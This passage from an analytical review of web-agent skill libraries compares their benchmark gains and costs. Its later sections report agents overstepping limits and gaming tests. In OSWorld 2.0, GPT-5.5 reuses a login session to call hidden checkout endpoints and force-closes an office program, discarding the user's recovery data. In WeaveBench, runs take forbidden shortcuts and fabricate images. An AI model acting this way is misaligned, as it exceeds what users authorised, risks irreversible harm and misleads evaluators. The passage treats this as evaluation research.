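The table compares agents with and without learned skills, using the same language model within each row.

| System | Model | Test | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWeaver | GPT-4o | WebArena | 22.6% | 29.8% | 7.2 |
| SkillWeaver | GPT-4o-mini | WebArena | 9.2% | 14.1% | 4.9 |
| Agent Skill Induction | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | WebArena | 32.7% | 40.4% | 7.7 |
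| WALT | GPT-5-mini | VisualWebArena classifieds | 57.5% | 61.5% | 4.0 |
| WebXSkill, grounded | GPT-5 | 154 WebArena tasks | 59.7% | 69.5% | 9.8 |
| WebXSkill, guided | Qwen3.5-122B | 154 WebArena tasks | 45.5% | 53.9% | 8.4 |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise relative gains, but their text and table give different figures for some of them. Calculated from the success rates, the relative gain is 32% for GPT-4o and 53% for GPT-4o-mini, although GPT-4o, the stronger model, gained more percentage points. Both models improved on all five WebArena sites, and GPT-4o completed about 55 more of the 764 single-site tasks.

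SkillWeaver's test on live websites was much smaller, with 57 tasks. The agent completed 56.2% of them with skills and 40.2% without. Judging by the rates for each site, skills led to nine more successes: five on a site about medicines, three on a flight site and one on a recipe site. The success rate didn't change on the fourth site, which sells cars. In four of the nine car tasks, the functions brought the agent to the right page state, but it failed at the final steps, which required it to interpret what the page showed.

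Wang and colleagues compared Agent Skill Induction, which stores skills as functions, with a static agent and with Agent Workflow Memory, which stores them as text. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role, the static agent completed 32.7% of WebArena tasks, Agent Workflow Memory 36.3% and Agent Skill Induction 40.4%. Agent Skill Induction also took fewer steps on average (5.0) than the static agent (5.6) or Agent Workflow Memory (5.9).

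Most of the advantage of functions over text may come from testing the skills, which Agent Workflow Memory can't do. When Wang and colleagues gave the agent tested skills on the WebArena shop, it completed 40.1% of tasks with the skills written as functions and 39.0% with them written as text, a difference of two tasks.

Functions helped more on long tasks. Wang and colleagues wrote requests with several parts, such as changing both the billing and the shipping address after a move, and measured how many checkpoints the agent reached. Across the five sites, the static agent reached an average of 41% of checkpoints, the agent with text workflows 59% and the agent with functions 80%. On the address task, the static agent ran out of its 50 steps, while the agent with text workflows took 27 and the agent with functions took four. Wang and colleagues chose these tasks because functions suit repeated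 procedures, so the results show what skills can do in favourable conditions.

WALT's main results are 50.1% on WebArena and 52.9% on VisualWebArena, where the best earlier system in Prabhu and colleagues' comparison scored 50.2%. These scores belong to a complete agent, in which GPT-5 plans and GPT-5-mini operates the browser. Besides its functions, the agent has a better page parser and an external checker, and it retrieves a summary of an earlier attempt at a similar task. Prabhu and colleagues measured the functions' own contribution only on the classifieds site:

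| Model | Success without functions | Success with functions | Average steps without | Average steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.9% | 36.4% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 55.3% | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.5% | 61.5% | 8.9 | 6.5 |

Prabhu and colleagues conclude from these results that stronger models benefit more from functions. But the gains are only about four, six and nine of the site's 234 tasks. The reduction in steps is more convincing. They also report, in the later version of their paper, that WALT raised the success rate on 139 live websites by 20.5% over an agent without functions.

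WebXSkill has the largest gain in the first table, solving about 15 more of the 154 tasks with GPT-5. Wang and colleagues also tested an agent that had no skills but could choose up to three browser actions at once. Its results on each site imply an overall success rate of about 63%, so an agent can get some of the benefit of longer actions without learning skills.

Much of WebXSkill's gain depended on checking the skills and offering them on the right pages. Without the step that runs each skill and discards those that fail, the success rate fell to 55.2%, lower than with no skills. When skills were not grouped by page address, it was 59.1%, about the same as with no skills.

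On the live websites of WebVoyager, WebXSkill raised GPT-5's success rate from 71.9% to 86.1%. When Wang and colleagues replaced the site-specific skills with ones from WebArena, given as instructions, the agent still completed 85.1% of tasks. In this test, at least, most of the benefit came from general advice about using websites rather than knowledge of a particular site. On Online-Mind2Web, another test on live sites, the gain ranged from about 10 to 14 points depending on which model judged the attempts.

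### The 2026 retest

Lou and colleagues tested model-written functions on a much larger scale in *The Tool Illusion*. They ran three agents with five language models on both WebArena and VisualWebArena: WALT, SkillWeaver, and a hybrid agent by Song and colleagues that uses human-written server APIs. For the main test, they used the functions the original researchers had released. They also fixed faults in WALT's code, including login problems, and obtained results close to the published ones before changing the models.

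These are the success rates on WebArena, without and then with each library:

| Model | WALT | SkillWeaver | Human-written APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9% → 50.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% | 36.5% → 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.2% → 46.0% | 26.0% → 27.3% | 19.3% → 38.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4% → 28.6% | 11.0% → 13.1% | 10.1% → 22.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 44.5% → 46.6% | 32.8% → 30.4% | 26.2% → 42.7% |
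| Mistral Large 3.1 | 35.3% → 40.2% | 23.6% → 22.9% | 16.6% → 31.2% |

The results on VisualWebArena were similar, though the human-written APIs helped less:

| Model | Change with WALT | Change with SkillWeaver | Change with human-written APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.9 points | −3.5 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | +1.6 | −1.6 | +8.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | +7.1 | +2.0 | +5.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | +0.8 | −3.6 | +4.0 |
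| Mistral Large 3.1 | +2.5 | −1.7 | +5.9 |

The human-written APIs helped every model on both tests. With model-written functions, GPT-5 did worse in all four comparisons and GPT-5-nano did better in all four. The other models had mixed results with SkillWeaver's functions and mostly small gains with WALT's.

GPT-5 scored 2.0 points lower on WebArena with WALT, a loss small enough that chance could explain it. Lou and colleagues give one score for each setting, and when Hajimiri and colleagues repeated their own experiments, scores on a single site often varied by one to three points between runs. Chance is less likely to explain four losses in a row.

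The choice of agent made a larger difference than the model-written functions. Without any functions, GPT-5 completed 52.9% of WebArena tasks in WALT's agent but only 39.2% in SkillWeaver's and 36.5% in the hybrid agent. These agents observe pages differently, and the original WALT agent could take 30 steps per task while SkillWeaver's could take ten. Even with the human-written APIs, GPT-5 did slightly worse than in WALT's agent without functions.

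Prabhu and colleagues compared WALT's score of 50.1% on WebArena with 29.8% for SkillWeaver, 38.9% for the hybrid agent and 40.4% for Agent Skill Induction, all of which used older models. They did not report how WALT's agent performed on WebArena without functions. In the retest, it scored 52.9% without them, although GPT-5 both planned and operated the browser. Most of WALT's lead over the older systems therefore seems to come from its language model and agent design.

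Prabhu and colleagues ran their ablation on VisualWebArena's classifieds site, which also turned out to be a favourable one for WALT's functions. In the retest, the functions helped all five models there. GPT-5 gained 3.4 points on the classifieds site but lost 2.4 on the shop and 3.8 on the forum.

Lou and colleagues also removed the screenshots that GPT-5 received along with the page text. On WebArena's forum, this lowered the score of WALT's agent by 9.7 points when it had no functions and by 2.7 points when it had them. The functions may have replaced some steps that required seeing the page. On the shop's administration site, however, the score fell slightly more with the functions than without them.

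### Strong builders and weak users

Lou and colleagues explain the mixed results by comparing the model that wrote the functions with the model that used them. They infer from the default settings that GPT-5-mini wrote WALT's functions. The three models that scored lower than GPT-5-mini without functions all improved with them. GPT-5-mini's score hardly changed, and GPT-5's fell. SkillWeaver's functions came mainly from GPT-4o, and only GPT-5-nano was clearly weaker than GPT-4o and consistently improved with the functions.

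To test this explanation, Lou and colleagues had three different models build new functions for two WebArena sites:

| Site and builder | GPT-5 as user | GPT-5-mini as user | GPT-5-nano as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shop administration, SkillWeaver** | | | |
| No functions | 43.4% | 25.3% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 28.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8% | 29.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5 | 44.5% | 31.3% | 17.6% |
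| **Forum, WALT** | | | |
| No functions | 47.4% | 38.6% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 37.7% | 31.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.5% | 33.3% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 43.0% | 29.8% |

GPT-5-nano gained from every builder's functions, and most from GPT-5's. Lou and colleagues describe this as passing ability from a stronger model to a weaker one. Once a strong model has worked out how to search a site and put the steps into a function, a weak model only has to supply the search terms. GPT-5 gained only about one point from its own functions, and on the forum it lost almost ten points with GPT-4o's. A strong model could have found the steps anyway, and it may do worse if it follows a poorer plan.

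This helps reconcile earlier claims that seemed to conflict. Zheng and colleagues found that weaker models benefited more, at least in relative terms, and their weaker model used functions that GPT-4o had helped build. Prabhu and colleagues found the opposite, but all their comparisons used functions from one builder on one site.

Some results still don't fit. GPT-4.1 was much weaker than GPT-5-mini on the classifieds site, yet in Prabhu and colleagues' ablation it gained less than GPT-5-mini did from functions that GPT-5-mini had probably written. The difference was about five tasks and may be due to chance. A clearer exception is Agent Skill Induction, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 7.7 points from functions it had written itself. GPT-4o also gained from SkillWeaver's functions, although o3-mini had helped build them in the later stages. Models of that period made more mistakes on web pages,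 so fixed steps may have helped them even when they had come up with the plan themselves.

Human-written APIs helped every model, including GPT-5, and the builder's ability can't fully explain this either. Those APIs cover more of each site's functions, and some return in one request what takes many steps to get in the browser.

Tests outside the web have also found that self-written skills are unreliable. According to *SkillRet* (2026), the benchmark SkillsBench covered 86 tasks in 11 domains and found gains from human-selected skills but no average gain from agent-generated ones. *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) cites a finding that on 87% of tasks, at least one language model got no benefit from a skill offered to several models. A developer who switches models therefore has reason to retest an existing skill library.

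Lou and colleagues tested a text version of SkillWeaver's functions. GPT-5 did better with the text than with the functions or no skills, but GPT-5-nano did not get the same benefit. WebXSkill reports the opposite pattern. GPT-5 did slightly better when a program performed the steps, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B did better when it followed instructions, completing 49.4% of WebArena tasks compared with 44.2% when a program performed them.

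The difference may come from how the two systems present text. Lou and colleagues gave the agent descriptions of whole procedures, and a weak model may struggle to choose and apply the right part. WebXSkill offers skills for the current page and gives detailed steps after the agent chooses one. Neither study compared the two directly, so there is no general rule yet for which models should receive text.

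### Unused functions and token cost

A skill can help only if the agent uses it. Many of SkillWeaver's functions went unused on WebArena, but that partly reflects the size of the library. The number of tasks on which the agent used a function is more informative:

| Library | Tasks with no function used | Success on those tasks | Tasks with one function used | Success on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
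| WALT | 45% | 56.3% | 37% | 43.6% |
| SkillWeaver | 21% | 42.1% | 54% | 39.2% |
| Human-written APIs | 11% | 39.0% | 37% | 50.3% |

WALT's agent used no functions on nearly half of the tasks, which limits how much the library could have contributed overall. With both model-written libraries, the agent succeeded more often when it didn't use a function. The agent may have handled easy tasks directly and used functions for harder ones, so this doesn't prove that functions caused failures.

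Even when a function works, it often leaves part of the task to the agent. Wang and colleagues examined WebXSkill's failures and found that in 38% of them, the skills ran successfully but the agent made a mistake afterwards. In another 36%, the agent used no skill. The most common mistake was completing the steps correctly and then reporting the wrong answer. A search function, for example, wouldn't prevent this because the agent still has to interpret the results.

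In Lou and colleagues' tests, all three libraries generally increased the number of tokens the agents used, especially the human-written APIs, which averaged 437 per site. The agent has to read descriptions of the available functions, and with a large library it also spends steps searching for the right one. Only WALT, with about eight functions per site, reduced the number of steps. SkillWeaver's functions left it roughly unchanged because they saved steps on some tasks but added steps on others, where the agent had to correct failed calls.

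Replacing eight clicks with one call may reduce token use by less than seven eighths. If the agent has to read a long list of functions at every step, that reading may use more tokens than the call saves.

### Skills or extra steps

Online learning also uses extra tokens, because the agent writes and tests skills while it works on users' tasks. Hajimiri and colleagues asked whether those tokens would be better used for more attempts at the task itself. They compared a plain agent with agents using Agent Workflow Memory, Agent Skill Induction and ReasoningBank, which stores reasoning strategies as text. The learning agents could take ten steps per task, while the plain agent could take 15 and received pages with duplicated text removed.

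The table shows average success rates on four WebArena sites, with tokens per task (in thousands) in parentheses. Hajimiri and colleagues ran each test three times.

| Model | Plain agent | Agent Workflow Memory | Agent Skill Induction | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% (74) | 39.3% (99) | 41.0% (107) | 39.3% (83) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% (90) | 27.0% (89) | 29.0% (100) | 24.6% (81) |
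| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% (96) | 38.0% (115) | 40.2% (126) | 37.0% (102) |

The plain agent had the highest average score with all three models. The closest result was on the forum with Gemini 3 Flash, where it and Agent Workflow Memory both scored 47.5%. The plain agent used fewer tokens to reach that score, and it beat Agent Workflow Memory when Hajimiri and colleagues allowed it more steps. On a separate set of office tasks, the plain agent tied with ReasoningBank and beat Agent Skill Induction by about seven points.

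These results don't rule out that skills helped at ten steps, because the plain agent also had shorter page text, which might have helped the other systems too. Hajimiri and colleagues do show that a gain over a ten-step agent isn't enough to justify online learning, since the same money could pay for more steps. They suggest that newer models need stored plans less because they can already work out many of the steps themselves.

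The comparison doesn't cover SkillWeaver, WALT or WebXSkill, which do most of their work before the test. The published tests of skill libraries described here also don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5. If the pattern in Lou and colleagues' results continues, these models would gain little from functions that an older model wrote.

### Prior access to test sites and tasks

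SkillWeaver's agent explores each WebArena site for 160 iterations before the test, while the baseline agent has never used the site. This setup reasonably represents an office tool that the same agent will use for months, but it doesn't show how well the agent would do on an unfamiliar site. It also doesn't show whether writing functions is the best use of the exploration, because an agent that spent the same 160 iterations writing notes about the site might also improve.

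Agent Workflow Memory and Agent Skill Induction go further and learn from the test tasks themselves. They don't see the reference answers, and they learn only from tasks they have already attempted. But WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, about three per template. An agent that has worked out how to count reviews containing one word may later have to count reviews containing another. The score therefore measures how well the agent improves over a series of related requests, an opportunity the static agent doesn't get.

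WebXSkill's synthetic tasks could cause a similar problem if they resembled the test tasks. To check this, Wang and colleagues removed 196 synthetic tasks whose goals and steps were close to those of WebArena tasks, then rebuilt the library. The agent's success rate fell only from 69.5% to 68.8%, a difference of one task. A library made directly from test-task trajectories did no better, at 68.2%, although the agent used its skills more often and took fewer steps. Prior exposure to similar tasks therefore seems to explain little of the gain in this system.

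Another comparison in the same paper is less reliable. Wang and colleagues report that moving SkillWeaver's functions into WebXSkill's agent raised GPT-5's success rate from 37.4% to 59.7%, but the two figures don't appear to cover the same tasks. The 59.7% comes from the 154-task subset, while the 37.4% and its per-site results are identical to those Lou and colleagues obtained on the much larger set of WebArena tasks. With no skills, GPT-5 also scored 59.7% on the subset, which suggests that SkillWeaver's functions didn't help overall.

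### When a skill pays for itself

Even a useful skill may cost more than it saves if nobody needs it often enough. As with exploring a site, the break-even point is C/s, where C is now the cost of building one skill and s is the saving per use. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, calculate the saving as

s = (1 − q)c − c_p.

Here c is the cost of having an agent do the task, c_p is the cost of running the stored program, and q is the chance that the program fails and the agent has to take over.

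Ming and colleagues measured these costs for seven kinds of repeated task on phones, office software and WebArena's forum. They used three inexpensive models from 2026: GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash. For each use, a model made one call to extract the inputs from the user's request, and the program did the rest. For posting a forum comment, GLM used the equivalent of 437,000 input tokens to build the program. Each use saved about 123,000, so the savings matched the tokens spent on building after about 3.6 uses. Including the three agent runs from which GLM built the program raises that to 6.6 uses.

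Across the 11 programs that passed their tests, the break-even point ranged from 1.4 to 15.5 uses, or from 4.4 to 18.7 with the original runs included. The programs could also be more reliable than the agent. Six phone programs succeeded in 178 of 180 runs, while the agent succeeded in 157 with matching inputs.

These figures leave out failed attempts to build a program, which can be expensive. Nine of the 20 attempts that Ming and colleagues recorded produced nothing usable. On the forum task, DeepSeek spent at least 1,397,000 tokens without producing a program. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and F is the cost of a failed one, the expected building cost is

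C + (1/p − 1)F.

Suppose a successful attempt to build the forum program uses as many tokens as GLM used, but each attempt has a 55% chance of success and a failed one uses 1,400,000 tokens. Building the program then takes about 1,580,000 tokens on average, and it needs about 13 uses to save that many. If changes to the site also give the program a 5% chance of breaking permanently at each use, it will last about 20 uses on average, so the net saving is small.

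A library for a whole site usually takes longer to pay for itself because its functions replace only part of each task. In Kerboua and colleagues' WebArena-Pro tests, 300 tasks cost $386 with Claude Opus 5.5, or about $1.29 each. If exploring a site costs as much as 160 tasks, the library costs about $206. If it then saves 15%, or 19 cents per task, it pays for itself after about 1,070 tasks, as estimated earlier.

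Changes in the success rate can matter more than this saving. Suppose each failed task costs $5 of a person's time to fix. If the library raises the success rate by five points, it saves another 25 cents per task on average and breaks even after about 465 tasks. If it lowers the success rate by two points, as WALT's functions did for GPT-5 on WebArena, it breaks even after about 2,200 tasks. If it also makes each task use more tokens, it may never break even.

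Nobody knows in advance how often a task will come up, so Ming and colleagues propose waiting to see whether it repeats. Their system builds a program for a task only when past requests suggest that the program will save more tokens than building it is expected to use, including failed attempts. It also limits total token use to 25% more than the agent alone would have used. In simulations based on records of real requests, the system used 17.3% fewer tokens on average than having the agent do every task.

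## Agents that bypass the interface during tests

The systems described so far were designed to build shortcuts, but agents can also find shortcuts on their own during ordinary tasks. The most detailed evidence comes from *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that operate a whole desktop, including a browser.

The test has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts spread across an email inbox and a bank account. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Of the tasks, 62 require Chrome, and many use the test's own copies of websites. The agents work from screenshots and mostly use a mouse and keyboard, but they can also open a terminal and run code.

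Yuan and colleagues wanted to measure how well agents operate the visible interface, and they contrast their test with one that treats the interface as one tool among several. However, they score the final state of the computer, with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. They looked for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked. For example, if the user wants a walking route and the program checks only the waypoints, a driving route could pass. A search for such loopholes may still miss an agent that gives the user the right result by an unexpected method.

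### A hotel booking through hidden endpoints

In one task, the agent has to find Le Meurice, a hotel in Paris, on a site called TravelHub and select the Deluxe Suite for booking. The user will enter the personal details. A promotional popup appears over the search results and keeps moving around the screen. A person can easily follow and close it. An agent that works from screenshots sees where the close button is, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

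After repeated trouble with the popup and with buttons that did not respond, GPT-5.5 gradually left the visible pages:

1. It ran a script that collected the page's program code and searched it for the hotel's name. The hotel's listing and its "Check availability" button were on the screen at the time.
2. In the code, it found undocumented endpoints that could open the hotel's page and the checkout.
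3. It called the checkout endpoint through the logged-in browser session and supplied the hotel and room itself.
4. It wrote out the address of the checkout page by hand, including the dates, number of guests and price, and opened it.

The checkout page showed the right hotel and room. GPT-5.5 marked the task as done, and the run scored 1.0, the maximum.

The agent's last stated step was to verify the price. But it had put a price into the web address, so the page may have only displayed that figure. A real booking site would probably recalculate the price on its server. If it didn't, the agent could have shown the user a price the hotel had never offered.

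Claude Opus 4.7 got past the same popup and reached the checkout, so the popup did not make the task impossible. Reviewers counted this as handling the obstacle, but that category includes workarounds consistent with the task, so Opus 4.7 may not have closed the popup with an ordinary click.

### Why the booking counts as a safety failure

Yuan and colleagues classify GPT-5.5's run as a safety failure even though it reached the right page. They argue that the user asked for a limited action, and that the site's controls help enforce that limit by leading from the room to the checkout in a fixed order. GPT-5.5 avoided those controls and used the user's login as a credential for internal requests. They object mainly to the agent using what it had read in the page's code to change the state of the site, rather than to the reading itself. A safer agent would have kept trying the visible controls,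 asked for help, or stopped and explained what was blocking it.

They also see the case as part of a wider pattern in which agents respond to obstacles by giving themselves more power. In another task, LibreOffice became unstable while GPT-5.5 was editing a presentation. The agent forced the program to close five times, then discarded the recovery data that LibreOffice offered to restore. The command it used to close the program could also have closed any other LibreOffice document the user had open.

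The booking caused no comparable damage, since it took place on a test site and the agent left the personal details to the user, as instructed. The request also did not rule out other routes. The use of the login is more concerning. GPT-5.5 knew what the endpoint did only from reading the code, and a mistake on a real site could have confirmed a booking instead of opening a form. The scoring gave the agent no reason to be careful, because it would not have reached the checkout page if it had stopped to explain the problem.

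### How often agents left the interface

Yuan and colleagues examined 216 trajectories, one per task from each of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents bypassed the visible interface in 72 of them (about 33%) and extracted hidden application state in 30 (about 14%). The table shows the number of tasks for each model. A trajectory can appear in several rows, so the totals for bypassing the interface are smaller than the sums of their rows.

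| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Extracting hidden state** | | |
| Reading hidden browser state | 14 | 14 |
| Reading an application's internal database | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 14 |
| **Bypassing the visible interface** | | |
| Changing the system environment | 6 | 35 |
| Forcing applications to close | 11 | 12 |
| Changing internal state directly | 6 | 1 |
| Using hidden APIs | 6 | 3 |
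| Reusing login sessions for actions | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 27 | 45 |

The 33% covers a much wider range of behaviour than the hotel booking. Almost half of it comes from Opus 4.7 changing the system environment. The paper does not define this type of behaviour, but its separate safety checks cover changes such as getting around a program's sandbox or granting a user extra permissions. Changes like these can be dangerous, but neither they nor forcing a program to close gives an agent a new route to a website's functions.

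The last three types of bypass are closer to the booking case. GPT-5.5 has 19 entries in those rows and Opus 4.7 has nine. Because the rows can overlap, these entries represent between 12 and 28 separate runs, or about 6% to 13% of the 216. Nine runs, or about 4%, involved hidden APIs. Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface more often overall, but GPT-5.5 has more entries of the kind that a web agent could turn into a stored function.

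Bypassing the interface often didn't lead to success. In the runs that Yuan and colleagues annotated for behaviour, GPT-5.5 fully completed 14 tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 15. Even if all 29 of these runs included a bypass, more than half of the 72 runs with a bypass failed to fully complete the task.

The counts also don't show what prompted each bypass. Yuan and colleagues connect the behaviour to obstacles, and their detailed cases support this, but they don't report in how many of the 72 runs the bypass came after a blocked control. Some agents may have tried the hidden route first.

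Nobody appears to have published comparable rates for newer models. Yuan and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which had the highest score, but counted these behaviours only for the two models in the table. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), a company tracker from September, the official leaderboard had not changed since June 25. Such leaderboards compare task scores, which could rise through better use of the interface, more bypasses or both.

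### Scores without the intended challenge

Each task in the test has one or more labels for the difficulties it should present. The booking task, for example, tests "streaming interaction", in which the screen changes between the agent's observation and its action. To see whether an agent had really faced a difficulty, Yuan and colleagues gave each run one of three labels:

- **Handled:** the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it.
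- **Blocked:** the agent reached it and failed because of it.
- **Untested:** the agent never reached it, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut past it.

In one run labelled Untested, GPT-5.5 had to play Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player must jump over obstacles in time. It added a script to the page that read the game's pixels and generated the key presses. It reached a passing score, but the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 could react to a moving screen through screenshots. Its hotel booking seems to fit the same label, although it isn't among the published examples.

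Bypassing the interface may have raised GPT-5.5's score on streaming tasks. GPT-5.5 completed three of the six tasks (50%) and Opus 4.7 completed two (33%), which is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better with moving interfaces. If the published cases come from the scored runs, two of GPT-5.5's three successes were the hotel booking and the dinosaur game, and it would have only one success without them.

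The Untested label doesn't change a run's score. Its frequency doesn't measure how often agents bypass a difficulty, because the label covers both agents that got around the difficulty and agents that got stuck early. The same run can have different labels for different difficulties. An agent might skip a moving popup but still have to work out which of two conflicting emails to follow.

### Programmatic and visual working styles

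The two models also differ in how they usually work. Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 used 78% of its budget on code, APIs or file operations, while Opus 4.7 used about 37% on these and another 37% on the visible interface.

The same paper also classifies each run by its dominant strategy. Code, APIs or files dominated 71% of GPT-5.5's runs but only 14% of Opus 4.7's, which most often mixed code with visible controls. GPT-5.5 relied more on code by both measures, but the size of the gap differs between them. GPT-5.5 itself classified the runs by strategy, and people then checked the results.

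GPT-5.5 made meaningful use of code, APIs or files in 103 of its 108 runs, but only 27 counted as bypassing the interface. Writing a script to mask part of a video, for example, is an ordinary way to edit it and not a bypass.

Using code instead of the interface did not always produce a better result. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying data directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked more through the visible interface and preserved the row, but missed an approval that arrived while it was working.

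Yuan and colleagues ran each model once per task for this analysis, so repeated runs might produce a different set of bypasses. They describe the results as patterns, not causal comparisons. Because the models differ in ability, the study can't show whether GPT-5.5's preference for code made it more or less successful.

Agents showed a similar preference for code in a second test. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 114 tasks that required both the visible interface and code or command-line tools. GPT-5.5 took screenshots through the command line 2.2 times as often as it used the dedicated screenshot tool. *WeaveBench* also reports that on the original OSWorld, a test of visual interfaces, an agent that couldn't see the screen matched the accuracy of one that could, in half as many steps. Researchers had restricted that agent to the command line, so its result isn't evidence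 of a preference for code.

In *WeaveBench*, GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of tasks when a model judged only the final files. The rate fell to 33.3% when the judge also examined the agent's actions and gave no credit to runs with clear evidence of a forbidden shortcut. The 20-point drop includes more than interface bypasses, because Li and colleagues group using the command line to avoid required interface work with other failures, and half of the failures in that group involved fabricated images. An agent couldn't store a fake screenshot as a working route, though it might deceive a judge once.

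### From one bypass to a stored function

The agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* had no skill library, so no bypass carried over to later runs. GPT-5.5 needed 138 steps to reach the checkout. If it had stored the route as a function, a later agent might have opened the checkout with a single call containing the hotel, room and dates.

The usual tests would probably not reject this function. SkillWeaver checks that a function finishes without an error. Agent Skill Induction checks that a model accepts the result and that each call changes the page, as opening a checkout would. In WebXSkill, Wang and colleagues run each new skill in a test environment and discard it if it fails to run. All three checks are meant to reject skills that don't work, and this function would work as long as the endpoint stayed the same. WALT already favors changing the address over a series of clicks, though its published examples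 use the site's ordinary page addresses.

Storing the route would also separate it from the problem that prompted it. GPT-5.5 turned to the endpoints after the popup and buttons had caused trouble. A later agent would see a function for opening the checkout and might call it even when there was no popup, and the workaround would become the normal way to book a room.

A simple calculation shows how much more common the bypass could become. Suppose an agent makes n bookings and has a chance p of finding the hidden route each time. Without a library, it uses the route about np times. If it stores the route when it first finds it and uses it for every later booking, the expected number of uses is

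n − (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p.

If p is 4%, roughly the share of runs that used hidden APIs, 100 bookings would include about four bypasses without a library and 76 with one. The 76 is probably too high, because agents often ignore stored functions. If the agent chose the function for only half of its later bookings, the total would still be about 40.

Sharing the library would give the bypass to agents that could never have found it themselves. Calling a finished function takes much less skill than reading a site's code and working out its endpoints. Lou and colleagues found that weak models gained most from functions written by stronger ones, and the same could be true of a bypass. An agent that calls the function might not know that it bypasses the interface. SkillWeaver, for example, shows the agent a function's documentation but not its code.

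A stored bypass would also be harder for reviewers to notice. GPT-5.5's trajectory contains obvious signs, such as a page covered in program code and an address written by hand. A later trajectory that used the stored bypass might contain only a call to a function with an ordinary name, so reviewers would have to open the function or record the network traffic to learn what it did.

### Existing libraries of hidden routes

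Unbrowse shows that storing and sharing undocumented routes is practical. Tham and colleagues report that its shared library covers more than 500 domains and about 10,000 endpoints, all collected from the network traffic of agents at work. They call routes to sites that have not agreed to take part a legal "grey area". They write that Unbrowse does not get around login barriers, but that it does not yet check robots.txt, the file that lists which pages automated visitors should avoid.

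Unbrowse's developers built it to collect these routes, and anyone who installs it can know that. In the hotel booking, however, GPT-5.5 had an ordinary task and found the endpoints by itself.

Nobody appears to have reported an agent that finds a hidden route during a test and saves it in a library for later tasks. The papers on SkillWeaver, WALT, Agent Skill Induction and WebXSkill describe no such case. This is only weak reassurance. The models that wrote SkillWeaver's and WALT's functions were probably all weaker than GPT-5.5, so those libraries are little evidence of what a stronger agent would store.

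## When a learned shortcut counts as skill

WALT's sort function and GPT-5.5's hotel booking both open a page without using all the controls that normally lead to it. The sort function seems harmless, while *OSWORLD 2.0* classifies the booking as a safety failure. The arguments for and against counting such shortcuts as skill each combine several claims, some of which are true of only one of the two shortcuts.

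### The argument for counting shortcuts

The argument in favour has four premises:

1. The task names an outcome and leaves the route open.
2. The shortcut produces that outcome.
3. The agent uses only the permissions of the user it works for.
4. People take similar shortcuts, such as opening a bookmark or editing a URL.

Many tests do let the agent choose its route. WebArena accepts any valid path, and so does BreakingWeb, a test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026). BreakingWeb defines a task by the changes the agent should make to a site's data, but it also lists data the agent must leave alone. If a user asks an agent to mark five unread invoice emails as read, the agent fails if it also changes another message. An agent that can choose its route must still respect limits the user took for granted, so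 a stored function that marked the whole inbox as read would fail even though it saved clicks.

Other tests restrict shortcuts. Some WebArena-Pro tasks require the agent to view or type something, and *OSWORLD 2.0* is meant to measure how well agents operate the visible interface. Whether a shortcut is allowed therefore depends on the test's purpose as well as the task's wording.

It can also be hard to tell whether a shortcut has produced the outcome. A site can display "Saved" when its server has stored nothing, and a page can display a price taken from a URL the agent wrote itself, as may have happened in the hotel booking. A shortcut satisfies this premise only if someone has checked the result at its source.

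An agent has to stay within the user's request as well as the user's permissions. A login shows what an account may do, which is usually much more than the user has asked for. For example, a shop manager's account may be able to refund any order. If the manager asks an agent to look up one order, the agent has no authority to refund it, even though the server would accept the refund.

An agent that edits URLs is doing something similar to what many people do when they bookmark a results page or change a number in its address. However, few people read a page's code to find a request that the site has never published. A person with a bookmark has also usually found the page through the site at least once, whereas an agent with a shared library may never have navigated the site.

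The comparison has another problem when applied to tests, because a shortcut can be sensible in ordinary use and still provide no evidence of the ability being tested. People take taxis to work, for example, but a taxi ride would not show an examiner that the passenger can drive.

### The argument against

The argument against counting shortcuts as skill is mainly that they distort measurement. People read a web agent's score as a sign of how well it uses the interface, and a shortcut skips the interface, so a score that includes shortcuts overstates this ability. The skipped controls may also carry checks or ask for consent, in which case the shortcut could do harm even when the agent isn't being evaluated.

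What a high score suggests depends on the test. Critics have in mind a reading that *OSWORLD 2.0* invites, that a high score shows skill with buttons and menus. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that only 34% of public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, list graphical software as the main tool, so readers have less reason to treat a high score on that test as evidence of the same skill.

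"Using the interface" also covers several abilities. Yin and colleagues ran three models both with a text description of each page and with screenshots alone. The results differed widely on unmodified websites.

| Model | Success with page text | Success with screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 28.1% |
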